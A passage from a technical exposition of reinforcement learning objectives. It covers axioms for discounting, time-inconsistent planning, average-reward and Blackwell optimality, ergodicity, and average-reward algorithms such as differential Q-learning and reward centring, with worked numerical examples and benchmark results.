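Koopmans's programmes involve no chance and no actions. Two later papers start with four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for choices between lotteries. Under these axioms, an agent can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some other outcome doesn't change which one it prefers. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent that satisfies these axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function. The axioms don't determine how utility is divided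 over time, so each paper adds further axioms.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adds dynamic consistency: an agent ranks the policies it could follow after an action in the same way before and after taking it. The utilities it assigns before and after the action therefore represent the same preferences. Two expected-utility functions can do this only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So, for an action a in a state s,

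U(before) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × expected U(after).

The constant R(s,a) works as a reward and the multiplier Γ(s,a) as a discount factor. The argument applies to each state and action separately, so the multiplier need not be the same for all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar formula by another route. They ask which goals an agent can pursue by maximising a sum of rewards. Their additional axiom concerns histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Putting the same transition t (one observation and one action) in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

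u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, which has a utility of 0, then u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so u(t) is the reward for transition t and γ(t) is its discount factor. A factor of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward, a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 ends an episode. The agent's preferences determine which of these objectives it has.

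A varying discount factor is natural when actions carry different risks. In Bellman's gold-mine problem, the richer mine is more likely to wreck the machine. If V is the value of having a working machine afterward, the safer mine is worth 45 + 0.9V and the richer one is worth 75 + 0.75V, so the richer mine is better when V is below 200 and worse when V is above it. Koopmans's axioms don't allow the choice between today's options to depend on how good the future is, which is why his discount factor is constant and the later ones need not be.

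This is also consistent with Strotz's theorem, because the weight on a future reward now depends on more than the delay. It is the product of the factors for all the transitions leading to that reward. After the first transition, the agent drops that transition's factor from every remaining option, so their ranking stays the same, as it does with a constant γ.

Pitis even allows a discount factor above 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. In Pitis's main example, an agent walks forever along one of three cliff paths, with utilities of 100 for the low path, 0 for the middle and 50 for the high one. It can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Fitting a model with γ = 0.9 to the high path and the routes with jumps gives −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ below 1 puts them in the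 right order. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ, some reward function reproduces the best policy and its value exactly. The errors affect only the ranking of worse policies, but they matter for an agent that never finds the best one.

### Is consistency a demand of reason?

The main argument for thinking so is that inconsistent plans can be exploited. Suppose the person in the opening example is due to receive 10 in ten days. A trader offers to exchange this for 15 in eleven days, and the person would pay up to 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 for the exchange. Ten days later, the trader offers to reverse it, and the person would now pay up to 2.5. They end up with the original 10, minus two fees. An agent with consistent plans would never pay for both exchanges.

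However, the trader succeeds only because the person doesn't look ahead. Someone who foresaw the second exchange would refuse to pay for the first. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict over time, so long as they take the conflict into account. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points to another defence, making a plan and never revising it. The exploitation argument is therefore a good reason to plan carefully, but a weaker reason to have exponential preferences.

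Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a properly forward-looking person is bound to be inconsistent. Such a person cares about their well-being in every future period, which includes their concern for later periods. For example, suppose well-being today equals today's pleasure plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, 0.45² times the next day's, and so on. Today's well-being then puts weights of 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645 on the pleasures of today and the next three days. These weights are not exponential, because they fall by more than half after the first day and by only 10 per cent a day after that.

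Consistency can also conflict with two other attractive properties: keeping attitudes to time separate from attitudes to risk, and allowing people not to care when they learn the outcome of a gamble. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) report in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that, in general, standard models can't combine all three.

Even if rationality requires time consistency, exponential discounting follows only if preferences are also time-invariant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, and doubts that rationality requires invariance. Millner and Heal also think invariance is often hard to justify for groups. Exponential weights are easier to defend as a convenience, because they let an agent replan at any moment without tracking its age and they make Bellman's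 recursion work. These are substantial advantages for a machine, whose designers can choose the weights. Bowling and colleagues add that people's irrational behaviour doesn't prove that their goals are irrational, since stating a goal is different from pursuing it.

### Three ways to plan with inconsistent preferences

Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) trace three kinds of planner back to Strotz in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*. A pre-committed planner chooses the best plan now and binds their future self to it. A naive planner also chooses the best plan now, but replans at every moment without expecting to. A sophisticated planner expects to change their mind and looks for a plan they will follow.

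In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 followed by 3. At the first step, the agent weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so stopping at once is worth 8, the rewards 1 and 3 are worth 5, and the rewards 1, 1 and 3 are worth 9. At the second step, it weights the remaining steps by 3 and 1, so taking 3 immediately is worth 9 and taking 1 followed by 3 is worth 6. Measured by the first set of weights, a pre-committed agent follows its original plan and gets 9. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, but then switches to the immediate 3 and gets 5. A sophisticated agent predicts that switch, so it stops at the first step and gets 8.

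A naive planner can put something off forever. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker whose cost of quitting grows by about 65 per cent a year and who weights costs by 1/(1 + delay in years). If quitting now costs 1, the discounted cost is 1.65/2 ≈ 0.82 for quitting next year and 2.72/3 ≈ 0.91 for quitting in two years. The smoker therefore always plans to quit in a year and never does.

Pre-commitment prevents this, but it often means giving something up. Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest he could have used. He thought the risk of unforeseen changes in their tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often.

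Sophisticated planning doesn't require a binding device, but it may not give a unique answer. Take the agent that considers only two steps and can collect 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If it expects to collect at the next step, it should wait, and if it doesn't, it should collect now. It can therefore follow either of two stable plans, collecting at odd steps or at even ones. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds the same problem in a model of economic growth, where successive governments can't bind one another and a range of long-run capital stocks is possible. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as another reason to give agents consistent weights from the start.

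## What does the long-run average assume about patience?

An agent that ranks policies by long-run reward per step gives equal weight to rewards at all dates. Economists call this complete patience, and some consider it the right attitude for a planner who divides resources between generations. In decision theory, however, Ronald Howard first used the average to avoid infinite totals, in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Two years later, the statistician David Blackwell returned to Howard's problem. In an abstract reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one and treats it as the limit of discounting as γ approaches 1.

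### The optimality equation

Bellman had already shown that the best total over N steps grows like Ng, where g is the best average reward. The starting state adds a correction. Suppose the best total from state s is about Ng + h(s) when N is large, where h(s) is the differential value of s. By Bellman's recursion, this total must equal the best sum of an immediate reward and the total for the N−1 steps that remain:

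Ng + h(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s,a) + (N−1)g + expected h(next state)]

Subtracting Ng from both sides gives the average-reward optimality equation:

h(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s,a) − g + expected h(next state)]

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second subtracts g, the average reward per step, because the action uses up a step. The third adds the value of the state the action leads to, with no discount factor.

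For the machine that earns 2 when working and 1 when worn, the best policy is to repair it when worn, which gives a long-run average reward g of 4/3. If the working state has a differential value of 0, the worn state has a value of −4/3. Running the worn machine then scores 1 − 4/3 − 4/3 = −5/3, while repairing it scores 0 − 4/3 + 0 = −4/3, so repairing is better by 1/3. Only the difference between the two states' values matters for this choice, because adding 10 to both would leave the equation true. The values must average zero in the long run if they are to measure each state against earning the average throughout. Since the machine works two-thirds of the time, they are 4/9 for working and −8/9 for worn.

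The equation needs a small change if actions differ in length. One of Howard's examples was a taxi driver who chooses in each town whether to cruise, wait at a stand or wait for a dispatcher's call. The University of Iowa's *MDP Taxi* points out that Howard's treatment took no account of how long each trip lasts. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, give the general form, in which g is a rate per unit of time and the charge covers the action's whole duration, as in the SMART algorithm:

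h(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s,a) − g × expected duration + expected h(next state)]

Suppose repairing the machine takes three days instead of one. An owner who always repairs it gets two working days on average, which earn 4, and then loses three days, so the rate is 4/5 = 0.8 a day. Leaving it worn earns more, 1 a day, so g is 1, and a working machine is worth 2 more than a worn one. Repairing scores 0 − 3 + 2 = −1, and running the worn machine scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the repair took two days, the two options would score the same.

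If the best rate is the same from every starting state, the equation always determines that rate, but Yu and colleagues note that it may not fully determine the differential values. For example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for each step it stays in either of two places and −1 for each move between them. Then g is 1, and the equation holds for any pair of differential values that differ by no more than 2, even though the true value of both is 0, because an agent that stays in either place earns exactly the average.

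### From discounting to the average

The same equation connects the two objectives. Under a fixed policy, the expected reward at each step equals g + h(current state) − h(next state). Discounting these rewards and adding them up gives

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) − (1−γ) × expected [h(s₁) + γh(s₂) + γ²h(s₃) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow s. The constant g contributes g/(1−γ). The differential values almost cancel, because each later one enters once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and a weight smaller by a factor of γ. What is left of them is a weighted average of future differential values, which tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Therefore

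V(s) ≈ g/(1−γ) + h(s).

For the machine at γ = 0.9, the formula gives 13.78 when working and 12.44 when worn, while the true values are 13.79 and 12.41. At γ = 0.99, it is correct to two decimal places. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. A longer version adds terms in increasing powers of (1−γ)/γ, which approach zero as γ approaches 1.

The first term is the average multiplied by the effective horizon, so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the second term stays fixed. Any difference in averages therefore eventually outweighs any difference in differential value. If one policy averages 1 with a differential value of 50, and another averages 1.01 with a differential value of 0, the second policy becomes better once the horizon exceeds about 5,000 steps. A completely patient agent prefers the second policy.

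A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state at every γ above some threshold below 1. Such a policy exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The values of a fixed policy solve a finite set of linear equations, so each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, the ranking of these policies from each state stops changing above some γ below 1. A policy that is best from every state just above that point therefore remains best as γ approaches 1. It also has the highest long-run average reward, because the g/(1−γ) term dominates the discounted value near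 1.

Before that point, a higher γ doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to the patient choice. Grand-Clément and Petrik compare three options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 0, 6 and −8 on successive steps, and the third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9. The first is best when γ is below 1/4, the second when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again when γ is above 1/2, except that the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. A planner who solves the problem at γ = 3/4 might therefore choose the third option, although only the first is Blackwell-optimal. Earlier researchers, including Dewanto and Gallagher, missed this possibility. With suitable rewards, the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ rises.

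Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a value of γ that is always high enough, using only the number of states and the sizes and denominators of the rewards and probabilities. Their formula is very cautious. For the two-state machine, where the actual threshold is 2/3, it requires γ to be within about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ of 1, a horizon of some six trillion steps.

### What complete patience implies

One stream of rewards might give 1 at every step, while another gives nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step. Both have a long-run average of 1, so the average-reward criterion ranks them as equal. Even a discounting agent with a horizon of a million steps would value the second at only 37 per cent of the first. If the second stream gave 1.001 per step after its million empty steps, the completely patient average-reward agent would prefer it, although the stream's running total would take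 another billion steps to catch up with the first's.

This ranking is time-consistent. Removing the first thousand steps from a stream doesn't change its average, so two plans compare the same way after a thousand steps as they did at the start. This doesn't conflict with Strotz's theorem, which concerns weighted sums, because equal weights are exponential weights with γ = 1, and averaging keeps the result finite.

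But a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee that the agent will act. Suppose an agent earns nothing and can spend one step moving to a job that pays 1 per step forever. Moving today, tomorrow or in a million steps gives an average of 1, while never moving gives 0. An agent that considers only the average can put off the move every day without ever choosing an inferior option, and end up with the worst result. The optimality equation prevents this because it subtracts g, which is 1 here, from the reward at each step, including steps spent waiting. If being in the job has a differential value of 0, moving now scores 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 and waiting one more step scores 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

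Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, asked which preferences would justify using the average. One axiom is that dropping any finite number of payoffs from the start of a stream leaves it exactly as good as before. (Marinacci calls this time invariance, but it is much stronger than Halevy's property of the same name.) The other is complete patience. With finitely many dates, this means that the order of the payoffs makes no difference. The same rule gives absurd results for an endless stream. A stream that pays 1 on every second date and 0 otherwise contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, as does one that pays 1 on every fourth date. Each is a rearrangement of the other, so the two would count as equally good, even though the first pays twice as often.

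Marinacci therefore allows only rearrangements that preserve how often each payoff occurs, such as swapping every odd date with the even date after it. Together with some standard axioms and a technical condition, the two requirements imply that an agent ranks streams by their long-run averages, provided the averages exist. Some streams have no long-run average. In a stream of two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, sixteen 0s and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. For a bounded stream, (1−γ) times the discounted sum converges as γ approaches 1 only if the running average converges, so taking this limit doesn't give such a stream a value either.

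The usual convention is to take the lower figure, 1/3. Marinacci's axioms lead instead to the Polya index, which is the worst average over a late stretch that makes up a small fraction of the run. The index is 0 here, because such a stretch can fall entirely within a block of zeros. The difference rarely matters for an agent in a finite Markov decision process, since any policy that depends only on the current state has a well-defined average.

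### Breaking the ties

It is hard to treat all dates equally and still be sensitive to what happens on each one, a conflict that economists associate with Koopmans and Peter Diamond. For example, one stream might pay 1 on every even date, and a second might pay the same plus 1 on date 1. The second is better if every date's payment counts. But each stream is a rearrangement of the other, so treating all dates alike makes them equally good.

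Allowing only finitely many dates to change places avoids this contradiction. Another arises if the remote future must eventually count for little, as Bleichrodt and colleagues require. A single payment of 1 would then be worth almost nothing on a remote enough date. Equal treatment makes date 1 no better than that date, so the payment would be worth almost nothing on date 1 too, which contradicts sensitivity. Discounting gives up equal treatment, the average gives up sensitivity, and two finer criteria keep both but let the remote future count in full.

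Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its running total is never behind. The bias criterion chooses the policy with the highest differential value, also called bias, among those with the best average. The stream that starts with a million zeros has a bias of −1,000,000, while the stream that always gives a reward of 1 has a bias of 0. Blackwell's criterion can break ties that the other two criteria cannot.

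| Streams compared | Average | Overtaking | Bias | Every γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever, or a million 0s and then 1 forever | Tie | First | First | First |
| 2 and then nothing, or 1, 1 and then nothing | Tie | Tie | Tie | First |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, … | Tie | No ranking | Tie | First |

In the last row, the running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3 and so on for the first stream and 0, 2, 2, 4 and so on for the second. The lead changes at every step, so neither stream permanently overtakes the other. The first stream's discounted value is higher by (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is positive for every γ below 1 but approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Blackwell optimality is therefore still slightly impatient, since it ranks the earlier of two equal totals higher.

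Dewanto and Gallagher describe a sequence of criteria, introduced by Arthur Veinott in 1969, that runs from the average through the bias to Blackwell optimality. Each criterion uses one more term of the expansion near γ = 1 to separate policies that are still tied. The earlier criteria can be useless for tasks that end, such as a game of chess. Researchers often model such a task as an endless process by adding a final state that gives zero reward forever. Every policy then has an average reward of zero, including one that loses every game. The bias in such a model is the total reward, so it differs between winning and losing, but not between a quick reward and a slow one.

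### Moves that cannot be undone

A single g is enough if the agent can always find its way back from a mistake. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study problems in which it can't. For example, a robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on a plateau and 0.5 per step in the valley below, and collects a single payment of 3 for the descent. The best average is 1 from the plateau and 0.5 from the valley, so g now depends on the state, and the agent needs two equations. The first is

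g(s) = the maximum over actions a of expected g(next state)

and it picks out the actions that preserve the best attainable average. The second is the ordinary optimality equation, restricted to those actions.

On the plateau, the first equation rules out the descent without taking the one-off reward of 3 into account, so it would also rule it out for a reward of a million. An agent that maximises the average will not accept a permanent loss, however small, for any one-off reward, however large. A discounting agent will accept the loss if the reward is large enough. It goes down for 3 if γ is below 0.8, and for a million unless its horizon exceeds about two million steps.

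Complete patience also makes any recurring risk of permanent loss as bad as the loss itself. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the valley at each step, it is certain to slip eventually, so its long-run average is 0.5. Reducing the chance to one in a billion leaves the average at 0.5, but eliminating it raises the average to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention as a technical difficulty that a tiny change in a policy can cause a large change in its average. The average is also a questionable way to judge a robot that will be scrapped after ten thousand steps. With a one-in-a-million risk, about 99 per cent of such robots would never slip and would earn 1 at every step.

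### One life or many

Irreversible moves raise another problem when their results depend on chance. Suppose the robot can cross a bridge that leads with equal probability to a region that gives a reward of 3 per step or to one that gives none, and that it can never return. The expected average is 1.5, so by the first equation it should leave the plateau. But half the robots that cross will average 3 and the other half 0, so none will average 1.5.

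Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average across many runs. They prove that a weaker, long-run version of this property holds in a finite problem whose rewards depend only on the current move, if the policy always ends up in the same set of recurring states and doesn't visit them in a fixed cycle. The bridge doesn't meet the first condition because it leads to two separate regions.

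One of their examples is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80. But a robot that always goes direct makes an average of 99 successful deliveries before it is destroyed, for an expected total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The example is an argument against looking only one trip ahead. The expected long-run average already favours the safe route, which earns 4 points per step against 0 for the direct route.

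Their second example is harder to answer. A player starts with 100 and may stake any fraction of their current wealth on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent of the stake on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5 per cent per round, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent per round. After 50 rounds of staking everything, expected wealth is about 1,147, but the median player has about 7. Agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO didn't stake everything, but they still finished with less than they started with.

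Baumann and colleagues point out that maximising average reward doesn't solve this, because the criterion still takes an expectation over all possible runs, and a few enormous fortunes dominate it. They describe several methods that aim at the growth rate of a single run instead. One learns from data how to transform the agent's wealth so that its changes become ergodic. In this game the logarithm works, since for any fixed fraction the change in log wealth has the same distribution in every round. Staking a quarter of wealth each time is then best, and the median player has about 136 after 50 rounds.

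That is a choice about risk as well as time, and the right answer depends on whether the proceeds are shared. If a million players each staked everything for 50 rounds and then split the proceeds equally, each would probably receive close to 1,147, but a player playing alone would most likely lose almost everything.

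## Which objective suits a learning agent that never stops?

The optimality equations for both objectives assume that an agent can choose its action separately in every state, which it can't do in a large continuing task. A program that routes internet packets, for example, meets more situations than it could list in a table, so it uses a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, to turn observations into actions. This method, called function approximation, lets the agent treat similar situations alike, but the function can't represent every policy and usually can't represent the optimal one. The agent then needs the best policy that the function can represent. Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that, under discounting, such a policy usually doesn't exist.

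### When neither policy is better

By the usual definition, a policy is optimal for a given γ if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that an optimal policy always exists if the agent can choose its action in each state independently of its choices in other states. Otherwise, an optimal policy may not exist.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, A and B, and pulls a left or a right lever in each. In room A, the left lever pays 3 and the right pays nothing. In room B, the left lever pays nothing and the right pays 2. The agent should pull left in A and right in B, but its network can't tell the rooms apart, so it has to do the same in both. At γ = 0.5, its two simplest policies compare as follows:

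| Policy | Discounted value from A | Discounted value from B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

No policy available to this agent, even one that chooses at random, is optimal in both rooms, because pulling left more often always raises the value from A and lowers the value from B. The average reward is a single number for each policy, so it can rank them all.

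Naik and colleagues say that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem, because an optimisation problem needs one number for each candidate, but discounting gives each policy a separate number for every state.

### An identity that removes γ

One remedy is to average a policy's discounted values over the states. For an agent that never stops, the natural weight on each state is the fraction of time the policy spends there. With these weights, γ has no effect on how policies rank.

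Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time in state s. Under a fixed policy, discounted values satisfy

V(s) = r(s) + γ × expected V(next state)

Now average both sides using the weights d(s), and write V̄ for the average of V. The average of r(s) is g, the policy's average reward. If the agent's current state follows the distribution d, so does its next state, because otherwise the long-run fractions would change from one step to the next. The average of the last term is therefore γV̄, which gives

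V̄ = g + γV̄, or (1−γ)V̄ = g

In the example, the agent spends half its time in each room. Always pulling left has an average discounted value of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and multiplying by 1−γ = 0.5 gives its average reward of 1.5. Any other γ would give 1.5 too. Maximising V̄ is therefore the same as maximising average reward, whatever γ is.

Naik and colleagues add that the same argument works for any other weights on delay whose sum is finite, with the reciprocal of that sum in place of 1−γ. It doesn't work for the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because their sum is infinite.

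### Why greedy methods still miss the average

Q-learning does not maximise average reward at every γ, although the identity might suggest that it does. In the two five-step loops at γ = 0.8, going left forever is worth 1.49 at the junction and going right forever is worth 1.22, so Q-learning goes left. But averaged over the five states each policy visits, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 2. The right loop has the higher average because it takes the agent through valuable states, including the last one before the reward of 2, which is worth 2.97. A greedy method compares actions only from the agent's current state, so it doesn't account for how a choice changes which states the agent will be in when someone evaluates it.

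Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in small steps to improve its policy, have a related problem. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the gradient of the average reward has two terms when it is written with discounted values. The first improves the agent's choice of actions in the states it already visits, and the second changes how often it visits each state. Programs usually leave out the second term because it is hard to estimate, but leaving it out does little harm only if γ is close to 1.

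### Three replies

Defenders of discounting can give each policy a single score, its discounted value from the state where the agent starts. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this value as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods. By this measure, an agent in the example that starts in room B with γ = 0.5 should always pull right. Naik and colleagues object that an agent in a continuing task may never return to its starting state, so that state deserves no special weight. By pulling right, the agent gains 0.67 in discounted value but forever earns 1 per step instead of 1.5.

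The objection is strong if γ is only a convenience. But if γ reflects a real 50 per cent chance at each step that somebody switches the agent off, the agent can expect to get most of its reward in the first few steps, so its starting room should matter. The 2019 paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Discounting from a fixed start is a proper optimisation problem, though often the wrong one for a continuing task.

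Another reply is to make average reward the goal and treat γ as a tunable setting of the algorithm. Naik and colleagues accept this in principle. An algorithm could estimate discounted values and maximise V̄, and γ would then affect only how well it learned. But common algorithms are greedy, so changing γ can change the policy they search for. In the two-loop problem, a poor setting halves the agent's reward.

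The remaining reply is to raise γ until the greedy policy is also the best on average. Always pulling left is better from both rooms once γ exceeds 2/3. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to produce reward, which the agent doesn't know in advance. It is 0.84 for the five-step loops and 0.993 for hundred-step ones, and an agent that has never completed a loop can't tell how long it is. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small grid world where the threshold was about 0.83. Q-learning settled on worse policies when γ was lower and learned more slowly when γ was higher. The threshold also changed within one family of tasks, depending on the number of states and a constant in the reward function.

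Setting γ very close to 1 to be safe makes learning less stable, because noise and errors build up and the values of different actions become hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent at the junction plans to go right on every later pass. At γ = 0.99, going right now is worth 39.20 and going left is worth 38.28. At γ = 0.999, the values are 399.20 and 398.21. The difference is still about 1, but the values are ten times as large, so estimates that are wrong by half a per cent can now reverse the choice. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues warn in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026) that over long horizons a neural network may lack the resolution to separate the best action from the next best.

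### Algorithms that subtract the average

Average-reward algorithms avoid these large values by subtracting an estimate of g from every reward. Like Q-learning, they keep an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. When action a in state s gives reward r and leads to state s′, they compute an error and add that error, multiplied by a step size α, to Q(s,a). In the table, ĝ is the estimate of g, and max Q(s′) is the highest estimate for any action in s′.

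| Method | Error | Estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| R-learning | r − ĝ + max Q(s′) − Q(s,a) | Has its own update, after greedy actions only |
| Relative-value Q-learning | r − f(Q) + max Q(s′) − Q(s,a) | f(Q), calculated from the value estimates |
| Differential Q-learning | r − ĝ + max Q(s′) − Q(s,a) | Moves by η times the change in Q(s,a) |
| Q-learning with reward centring | r − ĝ + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s,a) | Moves by η times the change in Q(s,a) |

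Schwartz introduced R-learning in 1993. In Shtossel and colleagues' description, the agent first updates Q(s,a). If the action was greedy, meaning it had the highest estimate, the agent also moves ĝ toward r + max Q(s′) − max Q(s). It skips this second update after exploratory actions because they are not part of the policy it is evaluating. R-learning has two step sizes, and the need to tune both is a known weakness.

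Relative-value Q-learning, which Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar developed around 2000, replaces the separate ĝ with a function f of the value estimates, such as the estimate for one chosen state and action, known as the reference pair. This keeps the estimates from all drifting upward together, because a general rise in them also raises f(Q), which lowers every error and pulls the estimates back down.

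Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, removed the need for a reference pair. Their differential Q-learning uses the same error to correct both Q(s,a) and ĝ. Averaging the rewards received would measure how well the agent does while it explores, rather than how well the best policy does. An agent that chooses between the two five-step loops at random earns 0.3 per step, while the best policy earns 0.4. Differential Q-learning calculates the error using the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent then takes, so ĝ can approach 0.4 even when the agent chooses at random.

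Their proof uses the fact that every change in ĝ is η times the change in some entry of the table, so ĝ always equals η times the sum of all the entries, plus a constant. Differential Q-learning is therefore relative-value Q-learning with η times that sum as f and every reward shifted by the same constant.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent has always gone left, and its ĝ is 0.2. It tries the right loop and is now one step before the reward of 2. Its estimate for this state is 0, and so is its best estimate at the junction. The next step brings the reward and returns the agent to the junction, so the error is

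2 − 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 1.8

With α = 0.1, the estimate for the state before the reward rises from 0 to 0.18. In differential Q-learning with η = 0.5, ĝ rises by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, to 0.29. Both estimates are now closer to their correct values for an agent that always goes right, which are 1.6 for the state and 0.4 for ĝ. On later trips, some of this value passes to the state two steps before the reward, then to the one before that, and eventually to the choice at the junction.

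R-learning makes the same change to the value estimate. It then moves ĝ toward 2 + 0 − 0.18 = 1.82. With a second step size of 0.05, ĝ rises from 0.2 to 0.281.

If relative-value Q-learning uses going left at the junction as its reference pair, the estimate for that pair is also the estimate of g. It must therefore be 0.2, which makes all the estimates 0.2 higher than those above. The error is 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.8 again, and the estimate for the state before the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.38. The estimate of g stays at 0.2 until the agent next goes left. Once the agent prefers the right loop, it will rarely go left, so its estimate of g will be slow to catch up.

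### Reward centring

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to discounted methods. When γ is near 1, most of a discounted value is g/(1−γ), a term that is the same in every state and doesn't affect which action is best. An ordinary algorithm still has to learn this term separately for each state.

With ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.99, an agent that knows only the left loop values the junction at 20.4. When it first takes the same step from the state before the reward of 2, where its estimate is 0, the error is 2 + 0.99 × 20.4 − 0 = 22.2. Most of this error is the constant 0.2/(1−0.99) = 20, which the agent has already learned elsewhere. With centred rewards, the junction is worth 0.4 and the error is 2 − 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.4 − 0 = 2.2.

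Centring doesn't change which policy is best at a given γ, so at γ = 0.8 a centred agent still ends up going left. But it makes a γ near 1 much easier to use, and at γ = 1 the method becomes differential Q-learning. It could also let an agent change γ during training. For an agent that always goes right, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the ordinary value of the junction from 39.2 to 399.2, while the centred value stays at about −0.8. In the 2024 paper, Naik and colleagues suggest starting with a low γ while the agent knows little and raising it later, but leave this for future work.

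### An average-reward method for neural networks

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method for controlling simulated robots. SAC trains one network (the critic) to estimate values and another (the actor) to choose actions. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy, which is often uniformly random. The penalty keeps the agent's behaviour varied and makes it less likely to fail when conditions change.

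In the average-reward version, the critic's target is the reward, minus the estimated long-run rate of reward net of penalties, plus the value of the next state, with no discount factor γ. The actor moves toward a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(Q/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if two actions are equally likely under the prior and Q is higher by 1 for one of them, that action becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely when τ is 0.5. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this step never lowers the penalised average reward.

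### Benchmark results

Researchers have tested several of these methods on the same queueing task. Customers with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 queue for ten servers, and the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front. Accepting a customer gives the agent a reward equal to the customer's priority, but occupies a server that a higher-priority customer may soon need.

Wan and colleagues ran differential and relative-value Q-learning for 80,000 steps, 30 times for each setting. Both typically raised their reward from about 2.2 per step, which an agent earns by accepting every customer, to about 2.6. The best possible rate is close to 2.7, but the agents gave up some reward by exploring on a tenth of their steps. Differential Q-learning did well across a wide range of settings. The performance of relative-value Q-learning depended heavily on which of the 88 pairs was used as the reference.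 It learned quickly if the pair was common under a good policy, such as accepting a priority-8 customer when two servers were free. It learned slowly with pairs in which all ten servers were free, which rarely happened. Knowing in advance which pairs will be common requires already knowing much of the solution.

In 2024, Naik and colleagues used the same task to compare discounted Q-learning with and without centring, over 50 runs. Without centring, performance fell when γ was close to 1. With centring, it kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η. The typical size of the learned values helps explain the difference:

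| γ | With centring | Without centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
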